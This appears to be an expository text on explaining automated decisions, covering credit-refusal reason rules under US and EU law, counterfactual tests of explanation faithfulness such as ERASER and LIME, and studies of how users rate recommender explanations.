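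A refusal letter may contain a second list of reasons. Under another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that used a credit score in refusing someone must disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries. Those factors explain the score, but the lender may have refused the applicant for something else. Under the official interpretation, disclosing them does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal.

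### Two circulars that the CFPB has withdrawn

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) considers a lender whose algorithm rejects an applicant because of her profession, but who tells her the reason was insufficient income. The CFPB thought this would probably break the law even if the lender believed that profession mattered because of its link to future earnings. A lender therefore can't give its theory of why a factor predicts repayment instead of naming the factor. The circular also considers a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops. Giving "purchasing history" as the reason would probably be too vague, and the lender would probably have to give details such as the type of shop or goods.

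An earlier circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), concerned models too complicated for their users to understand. The CFPB said that a lender could not use such a model if its complexity prevented the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding its own methods was no defence. In an endnote, the CFPB added that because post-hoc explanation methods only approximate the model, lenders had to be able to check the accuracy of the approximation, which it thought might be impossible for some models.

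The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The notice of withdrawal, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), covers 67 documents and sets out a new policy of issuing guidance only where it is necessary and reduces compliance costs. The agency objects that many of the documents misread the statutes, but does not single out these two. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", though agency staff should not rely on the documents during the review.

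National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that the CFPB issued Circular 2026-03 on May 5, 2026, with much the same message as the 2022 circular. The number may be an error for 2022-03, since the two circulars have similar numbers and content. Lenders should find the document itself before relying on the report.

The withdrawal leaves the basic duty intact. The circulars were statements of policy that imposed no legal requirements on lenders, and the sentences they relied on are still in the regulation's official interpretation and appendix. The CFPB did amend Regulation B in 2026, effective July 21, but the three changes listed in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, do not concern refusal letters. In practice, lenders no longer have the agency's worked examples or its warning about post-hoc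 explanations. They may also expect fewer investigations, since the CFPB announced in the withdrawal notice that it was reducing its enforcement to what statutes require. State authorities and other federal agencies still have their own powers.

One of the 2026 changes removed from Regulation B the "effects test", which let people challenge a neutral-looking rule because it harmed a protected group much more than others. If most people in the low-scoring occupations are women, a letter that faithfully gives occupation as a reason would still let an applicant see the problem, but she would have weaker grounds to challenge it under the regulation.

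### The procedure and principles actually applied

Article 15(1)(h) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this phrase means on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, or at least a sufficient reason why it could not. The court that was asked to enforce this finding wanted to know what the agency had to do in practice.

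The Court of Justice answered that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. The passage, quoted by the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, also requires the explanation to be concise and intelligible. Because of the word "actually", an accurate general account of how credit agencies tend to score people is not enough if this agency did something else in her case.

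The Court also held that the agency could not meet this duty by sending her a complex formula or a description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that the agency might instead tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. For the loan applicant in the table, the agency could say that an occupation worth 50 points would have brought approval, which is more informative than "type of occupation". This matters because the Court connected the right to an explanation with the right to contest an automated decision, and to contest one she needs to know how her data affected the outcome.

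Companies often object that their scoring method is a trade secret. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that, under the ruling, a company that believes this must turn to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The company can't simply refuse, and national law can't set a general rule that trade secrets defeat the right of access, as an Austrian provision did. The applicant may still not get the full explanation, but the authority or court will have seen what the company wanted to withhold.

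### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right applies to fully automated decisions. If a loan officer reads a score and then makes a real decision of her own, the applicant may fall outside it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant to cover such cases too. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, an unofficial guide from Agent Liability EU, the article applies to decisions based on a system's output even when a person is involved.

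The article covers the "high-risk" uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding on public benefits, but not critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organization that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it.

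The duty in Article 86 is broader than the one in Regulation B in one respect, because the bank has to describe how the officer and the program worked together. But Article 86 does not contain the words "actually considered" or "actually applied". Courts will probably read a similar requirement into it, since a false account of the system's role could hardly be meaningful.

It is not entirely clear when people can start using the right. The original timetable set the date at August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27, 2026. It postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains that the general date of August 2, 2026 stayed the same and that only certain duties and types of system got more time.

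Article 86 is in Chapter IX, separate from the main duties for high-risk systems, so the better reading is that it has applied since August 2, 2026. A bank could argue that the right depends on a system being high-risk, and that the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III do not yet apply. Until a court decides the point, a bank that uses such a system would be unwise to assume it has until December 2027 to comply.

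### A contrived reason for a census question

Judges have also rejected false reasons from people. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court reviewed Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's decision to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. Ross said he was responding to a Department of Justice request for data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that he had set out to add the question soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Justice Department did so only after Ross's department approached it.

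A majority held that the evidence before Ross could support adding the question, but five justices concluded that his stated reason was contrived and sent the decision back. The decision was therefore defensible on its merits, but it failed because the reason he gave did not explain it. This is evidence against the view of Babic and colleagues that an appeals court considers only whether the stated reasons are good, although most appeals do work that way.

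The decision has limits as a model for automated systems. The Court accepted that officials may have unstated motives, and that judges should not normally inquire into what an official was thinking. Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the Court had never before overturned an agency's decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. Regulation B is stricter, because a lender violates it by leaving out a principal reason even if the reasons in the letter are genuine. The Court also had emails and memoranda that predated the official explanation. Without them, enforcing the Voting Rights Act would have looked like a perfectly good reason.

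### How much detail, and who checks it

The same refused loan would lead to different letters under these rules. An American lender could write only "type of occupation." The kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested would tell the applicant what change in her data would have altered the result. Under Article 86, the bank would have to describe the score's role in the officer's decision. None of the rules clearly entitles her to the full table, so the applicant in Robbins's example, who knows that her debts counted against her but not how much, might learn nothing more in the United States.

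What counts as a factor is also unclear. The lender in the example uses five named factors. A model that takes in thousands of details about someone's purchases may combine them in ways that have no ordinary name. A lender could then describe the same influence as "spending habits", "payments to pawnshops" or a single payment on a particular day. The 2023 circular favoured the more specific descriptions. Regulation B still requires specific reasons, but lenders now have less guidance on how specific those reasons must be.

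Checking the reason is harder still. The two methods in the official interpretation suit a points system, where each factor has its own score that anyone can compare with an average. In many machine learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others, and the interpretation gives no way to decide whether another method's results are "substantially similar". The lender also chooses the method, runs it and writes the letter.

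The applicant sees only that letter. She can tell whether her income is low, but not whether it affected the decision. An authority with access to the program could rescore her application with a different income and then with a different occupation, and find the clerk's mistake within minutes. The rules on refusal letters do not require this test. Regulation B requires lenders to keep records, but her application form alone would not be enough to run the test if the lender had since replaced the model that scored it.

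## Checking an explanation against the decision process

A counterfactual test changes one factor to see whether the decision changes as the explanation implies. For example, the tester could rescore the loan application with a different income or occupation. The tester has to be able to run the program but doesn't have to understand how it works. The test has five steps.

1. Turn the explanation into a claim about what would change the decision. "Your income was too low" becomes "with a higher income and everything else the same, you would have got the loan". Some explanations, such as "we considered your whole profile", imply nothing of the kind, so no test can confirm or refute them.
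2. Choose the intervention: which input to change, how far, and what to hold fixed. Raising the applicant's income by $10 would prove little.
3. Run the program on the altered case and record both the score and the decision, because a score can move a long way without crossing the threshold.
4. Compare the result with a control, such as an equally large change to something the explanation doesn't mention. If random changes reverse the decision just as often, the explanation has not singled out anything important.
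5. Report the failures, along with the number and type of cases tried. An average over a thousand applicants can look good even if the explanations fail for nearly everyone who is self-employed.

### A director who made no difference

Suppose the video store now uses matrix factorization, with only two numbers in each list. A viewer's list is (0.9, 0.1) and a film's list is (0.8, 0.2), so the film's score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The store recommends anything above 0.60 and tells her, "We chose this because it has the same director as a film you loved." (The store and its numbers are imaginary.)

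The explanation implies that the score would fall if the catalogue listed a different director. The tester changes the name and runs the program again, and the score is still 0.74. Anyone who knows the formula could have predicted this, since it doesn't use the director's name, but a tester who sees only inputs and outputs has to run the test to find out.

An unchanged score could also mean that the test was broken, for example because the store had saved the old score and displayed it again. The tester therefore makes a change that should affect the score. She replaces other viewers' high ratings of the film with low ones, keeps the viewers' lists fixed and solves again for the film's list. As a control, she then restores those ratings and lowers the same number of ratings of other films.

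| Change | Film's list | Score | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.74 | Yes |
| Different director in the catalogue | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.74 | Yes |
| Lower ratings of this film | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.20 | No |
| Lower ratings of other films | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.74 | Yes |

The store's explanation was about why it chose the film, and the director's name played no part in that choice. The director may still have mattered indirectly, as the store might object, because her admirers gave the film its high ratings. But that is a claim about the viewers, and changing a name in the catalogue doesn't test it.

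In *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration*, Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on three recommenders, one of which used matrix factorization. They hid the items in a user's history that an explanation ranked as most important and checked how far the recommended item fell. In their illustration, *The Lion King* drops sharply in the ranking once the films that supposedly led to it are hidden. One of their measures divides the recommended item's score after the removal by its score before. If hiding two films cut the score from 0.74 to 0.37, the result would be 0.5. A lower result would mean that the hidden films mattered more. According to Barkan and colleagues, most research on explaining recommendations has looked at qualities such as persuasiveness and satisfaction, with little attention to whether the explanations reflect the model.

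### Three measures called fidelity

Researchers use the word "fidelity" for three different quantities, which have little to do with each other.

Coverage is the share of recommendations for which some explanation is available. *Knowledge is Power, Understanding is Impact* (2023) calls this share "fidelity" for recommenders that explain a product by a chain of links between it and the customer. One such recommender could explain nearly every film on lists of up to 50, but only 78% of a list of 100. Shmaryahu and colleagues also report coverage for their simple recommenders.

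Surrogate agreement is the share of cases in which a surrogate model gives the same output as the original. Jacovi and Goldberg call this "fidelity".

Causal agreement is the share of counterfactual tests in which the decision responds as the explanation implies. It is the only one of the three measures that measures faithfulness directly, and the closest to what Barkan and colleagues mean by the term.

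To see how far they can diverge, suppose the store considers 100 films for one viewer and recommends 40. For 38 of the 40, it can truthfully say that she has given high ratings to other films by the same director. A surrogate that recommends every film by those directors picks these 38 and 8 that the store doesn't recommend, and it misses the store's other 2, so it disagrees with the store about 10 films. When a tester replaces the director of each of the 38 films in the catalogue with one whose work the viewer dislikes, the store still recommends all 38.

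| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | recommendations with an explanation ÷ all recommendations | 38/40 = 95% |
| Surrogate agreement | cases where both models give the same output ÷ all cases | 90/100 = 90% |
| Causal agreement | tests where the decision responds as implied ÷ all tests | 0/38 = 0% |

Coverage is high because it only counts sentences. The store could reach 100% by telling every customer that she has good taste. The surrogate does well because people who like one film by a director tend to like the others, so choosing films by director gives much the same results as choosing them by ratings.

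Causal agreement can also mislead if the tester chooses easy tests. Most details in a catalogue make no difference to the program, and an explanation that omits them correctly implies that they don't matter. If the tester adds 962 changes to such details to the 38 changes above, causal agreement rises to 96%. She should therefore report causal agreement separately for the factors the explanation names and those it omits.

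Some explanations give each factor a number, which allows a finer test. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe a measure called infidelity:

infidelity = average of (predicted change in score − observed change in score)²

If the store said that the director contributed 0.30 of the film's 0.74 score, removing the director should lower the score by 0.30. The observed change is zero, so this test adds a squared error of 0.09 to the average, which would be zero for a perfect explanation.

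### Erasing the evidence

For programs that classify text, a common test is to delete the words that an explanation cites. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven collections of texts, including film reviews and factual claims with their sources, in which people had marked the evidence for the right answer. They proposed two measures, both based on the probability that the model gives to its original answer:

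comprehensiveness = probability with the full text − probability without the cited words

sufficiency = probability with the full text − probability with the cited words alone

Suppose a model gives a 90% probability that a review is negative, and an explanation cites two of its sentences. If the probability drops to 40% when those sentences are removed, comprehensiveness is 0.50, which suggests that the prediction depended on them. If the probability drops only to 85% when the model is given those sentences alone, sufficiency is 0.05. Despite its name, a low sufficiency score is good, because it means the two sentences were nearly enough on their own. Comprehensiveness here tests necessity, and differs from the completeness that Kulesza and colleagues discuss. *Comparative Explanations via Counterfactual Reasoning in Recommendations* (2025) applies the same two ideas to recommenders, by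 removing the product features that an explanation names or by using only those features.

DeYoung and colleagues also deleted words at random as a control. On the factual claims, deleting words chosen by a model's attention weights lowered the probability by 0.037 on average. Random deletion lowered it by 0.034, so the first drop is little evidence that the model relied on the chosen words. The two methods also had the same sufficiency score, 0.122. Words chosen by another method, LIME, scored much better, with 0.212 for comprehensiveness and 0.014 for sufficiency.

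On the film reviews, attention agreed best with the passages people had marked, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME. But deleting the words LIME chose had a larger effect on the model, 0.187 against 0.129. A reader comparing the two explanations would probably have preferred attention, even though it was less faithful.

### Fitting a simple model around one decision

LIME builds a surrogate for a single decision. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe how it works.

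1. It splits the case into parts that a person can recognize, such as the words of an email or patches of a photograph.
2. It makes many altered copies, often thousands, each with a random selection of parts missing, and runs the original model on all of them.
3. It gives more weight to copies that resemble the original case.
4. It fits a linear model, which adds up one number for each part, and limits how many parts can have a number. These numbers are the explanation.

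If *f* is the original model, *g* the linear one and *w* the weight of a copy *z*, the fitting minimizes the following sum over all the copies:

Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where *D* is the distance from the original case and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. The result describes the model's behaviour near this case, so a factor that matters here may not matter for distant cases.

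Rudin thinks ProPublica mistakenly credited a factor that is only correlated with the real one. LIME is less prone to this mistake because it removes parts of the input at random, which separates words that usually occur together. If its explanation closely fits the model's outputs on these altered copies, that is some evidence about what causes the model's decisions.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that sorted internet posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The program was right about 94% of the posts held back for testing, but LIME showed that one of its decisions rested on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The explanation was useful because its absurdity exposed a fault that a tool designed to produce sensible explanations might have hidden.

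Ribeiro and colleagues also describe situations where LIME can't work. If a program labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of patches will explain the label, since every patch is sepia. If the model behaves irregularly even close to the case being explained, no linear model will fit it well. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits and showing the result to the user.

*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting a LIME explanation involves uncertainties that users should not overlook, even though LIME is considered fairly robust to the randomness of its samples. A tester can check for these uncertainties by fitting the explanation several times. If the top three factors change between runs, the bank should not put them in a letter.

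### Faults in the tests

Altered inputs may be unrealistic. Deleting words from a review leaves text that no customer would write, and the score may drop only because the text has become strange. Changing an applicant's age to 22 while leaving her with 30 years in the same job creates a similar problem.

In *Learning Post-Hoc Causal Explanations for Recommendation*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2020) trained a network on real purchase histories to generate slightly different histories that still resembled real ones. Their system looks for the items most strongly linked to the recommendation across these histories, and gives no explanation if the customer bought none of them. The drawback is that several purchases may change at once, so the system has to estimate the effect of each one statistically.

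Barkan and colleagues measure the influence of a user's history by comparing it with several histories sampled from real users, because an empty history would be unrealistic. Their method then keeps the explanation that scores highest on a fidelity measure. A high score on that measure is partly a result of this selection, so an auditor should also use a different test.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that erasure tests can penalize some methods unfairly because they remove different amounts of information for different methods, and it proposes a correction. In a simple erasure test, the random control should delete as many words as the explanation cites.

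Testing factors one at a time can also mislead when one factor can substitute for another. Shanklin and colleagues describe a credit model that applies a penalty if either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so changing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. The tester has to change both together to find the effect.

An explanation can leave out important factors when two factors do harm only in combination. In one example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for refusal letters that averages each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. It gives 2 points to each of the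 interacting factors, so a letter with two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either named one. If the lender had recorded the applicant's use of credit wrongly, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

The procedure isn't obviously wrong, since it avoids counting the same 4 points twice. Shanklin and colleagues think Regulation B doesn't settle how to treat joint effects. But they find support in it for comparing a refused applicant with people near the approval threshold, as one of the CFPB's two methods does, rather than with very strong applicants.

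Finally, the measures disagree. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can each rank the same two explanations in the opposite order from the others. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can conflict because the first tests whether the model needs a sentence and the second tests whether that sentence is enough. If a review contains two equally damning sentences, either is enough for the verdict, so neither is necessary, while a sentence that the model needs may not be enough alone. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites earlier work in which several popular measures correlated only weakly, and recommends using several and reporting where they disagree. The methods that produce explanations also disagree, as *XAI-Units* (2025) notes, so an auditor can't use one of them as the standard for the rest.

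Reporting several measures is sensible, but averaging them would not help, because they test different claims. Shanklin and colleagues argue that requiring explanations to be faithful does not specify what an explanation claims about a model, and that this should depend on how the explanation will be used. For an applicant who wants to know what would have changed the result, the relevant test changes the factors she could correct or dispute. A developer looking for a hidden fault also needs to know which inputs are enough to trigger the decision.

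### How faithful is faithful enough?

Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind the tests in use up to 2020. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model gives similar answers to similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. The third is that some parts of an input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg don't endorse these assumptions, and the examples above show why the first and third can fail. A lender that uses income and one that uses addresses could agree about every applicant in a town, and the two factors in the credit example do not contribute independently.

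Researchers have mostly used the assumptions to prove explanation methods unfaithful, by finding a case where a method breaks one of them. Jacovi and Goldberg think this is unproductive, since any explanation that people can follow will fail somewhere. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want a way to say that a method is faithful enough to be useful.

Faithfulness could be graded by model and task, since a method might work for film reviews but not for answering questions. It could also be graded by type of input, down to a single case. A bank might find that its explanations pass 97% of tests for salaried applicants but only 60% for the self-employed. It could then use them for the first group and have a person investigate refusals in the second. A salaried applicant could still be given a wrong explanation, so the bank can test her file before sending her letter.

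### Convincing explanations that fail the test

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against asking people whether an explanation is faithful, because people who could tell would already understand the model and would not need an explanation. They also reject comparing explanations with evidence that people have marked, because such evidence shows only what the model should have used.

An explanation that helps users make better decisions isn't necessarily faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make fewer mistakes, even though the highlighting never showed what the model had relied on. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) therefore treats usefulness as a third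 quality, separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) shows how easily plausibility can improve on its own. The researchers placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and trained programs to name the garment. They also added clues unrelated to clothes, such as a coloured square in the corner that matched the right answer in up to 95% of the pictures. The programs learned to use these clues, and their accuracy fell when the clues became random.

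The researchers then tried to correct this in two ways. First, they trained the programs so that their explanations pointed at the garment. This raised the share of the explanation that fell on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy with random clues improved by at most 1.6 points. Second, they added training pictures that showed only the garment. This improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points and made the programs rely more on the garment, but the explanations became only modestly more plausible.

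Fidelity did not reliably rise with either improvement. Dembinsky and colleagues measured it by altering the parts of a picture in the order of importance that the explanation gave them. In one case with a strong coloured-square clue, after they combined both kinds of training, the program relied more on the garment and its explanations pointed there more often, but fidelity fell. The researchers think the explanations shifted towards the garment more than the program's reliance on it did. Before the training, an explanation that pointed at the square could be highly faithful because the program was using the square.

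These pictures were artificial, and the clues in medical images may be harder to separate from the real evidence. But a hospital could make the same mistake if it accepted such a program because its explanations highlighted the right part of the picture.

### Models whose explanation is the computation

With a points system, the explanation can be the calculation itself. It shows, for example, that an applicant got 10 points for her occupation, so nobody has to fit a surrogate model to find this out. Some designs try to bring this advantage to more complex tasks. *The FacT* (2019) describes a recommender that uses readable rules to sort viewers and films into groups and then learns a list of numbers for each group. A viewer can see from the rules how she was placed in her group, but the numbers may be as hard to interpret as those in ordinary matrix factorization.

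DeYoung and colleagues tested programs in which one part selects passages from a text and a second part receives only those passages, which they therefore regard as inherently faithful. On the factual claims, one such program scored 0.877 out of 1, about the same as the 0.870 of a model that used the whole text. On the film reviews, the best one scored 0.920, against 0.970 for a model that used the whole text. Rudin's hope that readable models need not be less accurate was therefore met on the factual claims but not on the film reviews.

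The guarantee also covers only which passages the second part received, not how it used them or why the first part selected them. The first part has read the whole review, and could in principle learn to pass on a harmless phrase whenever it detects a negative one. It therefore makes sense to test such models in the same way as any other, as Jacovi and Goldberg demand. Deleting the rest of the review and running both parts again would show whether the selection depended on text that the explanation leaves out.

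Putting a calculation into words can lose detail, as in a letter that says only "type of occupation", or add something that was not in the calculation. The system in *FIRE* counts how often a customer's reviews mention needs such as exercise, and how often a hotel's reviews mention features such as a gym. A model uses these counts to predict whether the customer will like the hotel, another method estimates which counts mattered most, and a language model turns those into a sentence. The system aims for sentences such as one saying that the customer will enjoy a hotel because it has a well-equipped gym and exercise is important to her.

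Both factors may have raised the prediction, but the sentence also implies that the gym counted because this customer likes exercise. The model might raise the score of every hotel with a gym by the same amount, whoever the customer is. To find out, the tester can remove the gym from the hotel's data and note how far the score falls, then do the same after deleting exercise from the customer's history. If the score falls by 0.2 both times, the implied connection is false, although each factor on the underlying list is correct. The tester therefore has to take the claim in step 1 from the sentence the customer will read.

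## Reading users' ratings of recommendation explanations

A store can ask its customers whether its explanations are good, which is much easier than running counterfactual tests. Customers can't see how the program works, so their answers won't show whether an explanation is faithful. The answers are still useful for measuring other qualities the store may care about, as long as it knows which ones it has measured.

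Suppose a video store recommends a film and adds, "It stars your favourite actor." The customer likes this explanation and rents the film, but the actor appears for only two minutes and she is bored. The explanation satisfied and persuaded her, but it wasn't effective, because it didn't help her judge the film correctly. It was also unfaithful if the store had picked the film based on other people's ratings.

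In *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, Tintarev and Masthoff list seven aims of explanations: satisfaction, persuasiveness, effectiveness, transparency (explaining how the system works), scrutability (letting users tell the system that it is wrong), trust and faster decisions. These aims can conflict, since an explanation that persuades someone to watch a film may lead to a worse choice.

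Which quality a rating measures depends on the question and on when the researcher asks it.

| Question to the user | What the answers can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| How good is this explanation? | Satisfaction | Whether it changes her choice, or improves it |
| How likely are you to watch this film? (asked with and without the explanation) | Persuasion, if the films and viewers are otherwise alike | Whether she will be glad she watched it |
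| How much do you think you will like it? (asked again after she has watched it) | Effectiveness | Whether the explanation gave the program's reason |
| Does this help you understand why you got this film? | Whether she feels that she understands | Whether she does |

### Invented reasons with good scores

In the first experiment in their 2000 paper, Herlocker and colleagues showed 21 explanations of one recommendation to 78 users of the film site MovieLens. The users rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to see the film. Two explanations that added no real information served as base cases and scored 4.51 and 4.53.

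The highest-rated explanation, at 5.25, was a histogram of the ratings that similar users had given the film. MovieLens used collaborative filtering, so the histogram was close to the actual reason for the recommendation. But a statement about how accurate the site's past predictions had been for the user scored 5.19, even though its accuracy figure was not based on actual data. The statement that the film starred a favourite actor scored 4.92, although MovieLens did not use the content of films.

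The site would have learned from this that a histogram makes people want to see a film, and that a made-up record of success works almost as well, scoring 0.06 points lower. Because the question was about seeing the film, the scores measure persuasion, and only for a single recommendation. The averages also don't show how much people differed. Tintarev and Masthoff point out that reactions to the favourite-actor explanation varied widely, probably because some viewers care much more than others about who is in a film.

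Language models make it easy to produce invented reasons in large numbers. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) used a recommender that searches a network of links between viewers, films, actors and genres, and outputs the path that led to each recommendation. In one case, it recommended *Dark Water* because the viewer had watched *Interstellar* and both films are dramas. A language model then wrote an explanation for the viewer. By varying the information they gave the model, the researchers produced 18 kinds of explanation, and they tested five of these on people.

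Each of the 216 participants saw eight explanations of one kind and rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on six statements, such as "I am satisfied with the explanation" and "The explanation convinces me to watch the recommended movie". Fourteen language models also rated the explanations.

| What the writing model was given, besides the film's title | Average from people | Average from language models |
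|---|---|---|
| The reader is a layperson; the goal is transparency | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| The same, plus the viewer's history | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| The reader is a layperson; the viewer's history | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| The viewer's history | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| The recommender's path | 3.12 | 2.61 |

For the top row, the writing model had no information about what the viewer had watched or how the recommender had found the film, so it invented a viewing history or a favourite genre. People liked these explanations best and the ones based on the recommender's real path to the film least.

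Participants may have rewarded detail, so these ratings are not enough to conclude that people prefer fiction. The path-based explanations were the shortest of the 18 kinds, at about 28 words in a single sentence, while the longest kind averaged about 150. Across the explanations that people rated, longer ones tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.458, where 1 would mean that the two orders matched perfectly). Texts that were harder to read also did better.

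The language models' ratings give some idea of how much length matters. The models also rated explanations whose writer had the path, the viewer's history and a description of how the recommender works. The writer ignored the history, so these explanations still relied on the path, though they were presumably longer. They scored only 0.25 points higher than the short ones, while explanations from the history alone scored almost a full point higher than the short ones in the sample that people also saw. This suggests that length accounts for part of the gap and content for more of it. But the judges were language models, and people never rated the longer path-based explanations. A better test would cut the invented explanations to 28 words, or expand the path-based ones without adding anything false, and ask people to rate them again.

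Users may also have rated the real path low because it was a poor reason. *Interstellar* and *Dark Water* are both dramas, but that is a weak reason to watch *Dark Water*. The writer of a path-based explanation had to use the link the recommender had found, however weak, while the writer of an invented one could claim whatever connection sounded best. A low rating for a faithful explanation can therefore reflect a real flaw in the recommender. Improving the wording would then hide evidence that the company's recommendations need work.

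The participants were also judging recommendations meant for somebody else. They had to imagine having recently watched certain films, so they had little chance of noticing when an explanation cited a made-up preference. A real customer who has never watched a western would notice if an explanation said she liked them. She still couldn't check a claim about how the recommender works, so made-up claims of that kind would probably be received just as well outside the experiment.

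Two other results show how little people's impressions of an explanation depend on what it tells them. Participants gave higher marks for transparency when the writing model had been told to aim for it, although the model had no information about the recommender with or without that instruction. The statement with the highest average rating of the six, 3.78, was that the explanation would help participants notice wrong recommendations.

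Participants who saw the same kind of explanation disagreed widely in their ratings. Their agreement scored between 0.043 and 0.111, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. The order of the top four kinds, whose average ratings lie within 0.14 points of each other, therefore deserves little weight. The gap between those four and the path-based kind is larger, and it also appears in the language models' results.

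### Crediting the explanation for the film

Ratings can mislead even when users rate the film rather than its explanation. Shmaryahu and colleagues' system attaches reasons from simple recommenders to the choices of a complex one. They tested it on 207 people, mostly engineering students. Each participant named five films they liked, then rated recommended films from 1 to 5, first without explanations and then with one explanation per film, which the system picked at random from those that applied.

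Films with a shared-content explanation, such as "you liked *j*, and the same actor played in both", had an average rating of 4.41, compared with 3.69 for films that people rated without seeing an explanation. The explanation seems to have raised the rating by 0.72 points.

But the system gives that explanation only when the film shares actors, a director or a genre with one the participant liked. Participants may well prefer such films whatever the system tells them. Shmaryahu and colleagues therefore also looked at films for which the explanation was available but not shown to the people rating them. Those ratings averaged 4.40, which reduces the apparent benefit of the explanation from 0.72 points to 0.01.

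The other explanations do no better in this comparison. The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ratings.

| Reason that applied to the film | Average when shown | Average when not shown |
|---|---|---|
| It shares actors, a director or a genre with a film you liked | 4.41 (39) | 4.40 (376) |
| Its description resembles that of a film you liked | 4.25 (21) | 4.63 (237) |
| Many people who like one of your films also like it | 4.04 (71) | 4.27 (508) |
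| People who like the same films as you also like it | 4.04 (26) | 4.62 (109) |
| None (the system showed a default message) | 3.11 (81) | 3.55 (386) |

The table doesn't prove that explanations made people like films less. Many of the ratings in the last column come from the first round, when the recommender could still offer its first choices, so the films in the two columns may have differed in quality. A film counts in more than one row if several reasons applied to it, and some of the groups are very small. These numbers could hide a real effect of a few tenths of a point in either direction.

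Shmaryahu and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether their explanations affected anybody's behaviour. Yet they conclude that two kinds of explanation, shared content and similar descriptions, were associated with higher ratings than no explanation. This is true only if films shown with these explanations are compared with all the unexplained films, including many that no explanation fitted. They could have avoided this problem by finding films to which an explanation applied and then randomly deciding whether to show it.

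Many participants never saw the explanations. When they had to click a button to open an explanation, they did so for 24% of the recommendations. When the screen showed the first few words and they had to click for the rest, they did so for only 14%. Some said afterwards that they hadn't noticed the option, and others that they hadn't needed an explanation to judge the film.

Later in the study, participants rated the explanations. "Many people who like *m* also like this movie" had the highest average rating, 3.83. The default message, "Our system predicts that this movie is a good match for you", averaged 3.66. This message is close to what psychologists call a placebic explanation, a statement in the form of a reason that carries no information about the decision. It still scored slightly higher than the explanation about people with similar tastes (3.59) and clearly higher than the one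 that listed everything the film had in common with all the participant's favourites (3.32).

The default message was true, because it stated what the system had predicted. Some of the more informative explanations falsely told participants that the system had recommended a film because of its director, when the complex recommenders had no data about directors. Participants gave these explanations, which said something useful about the film, similar ratings to the default message, which said almost nothing. The ratings therefore did not show which explanations were true.

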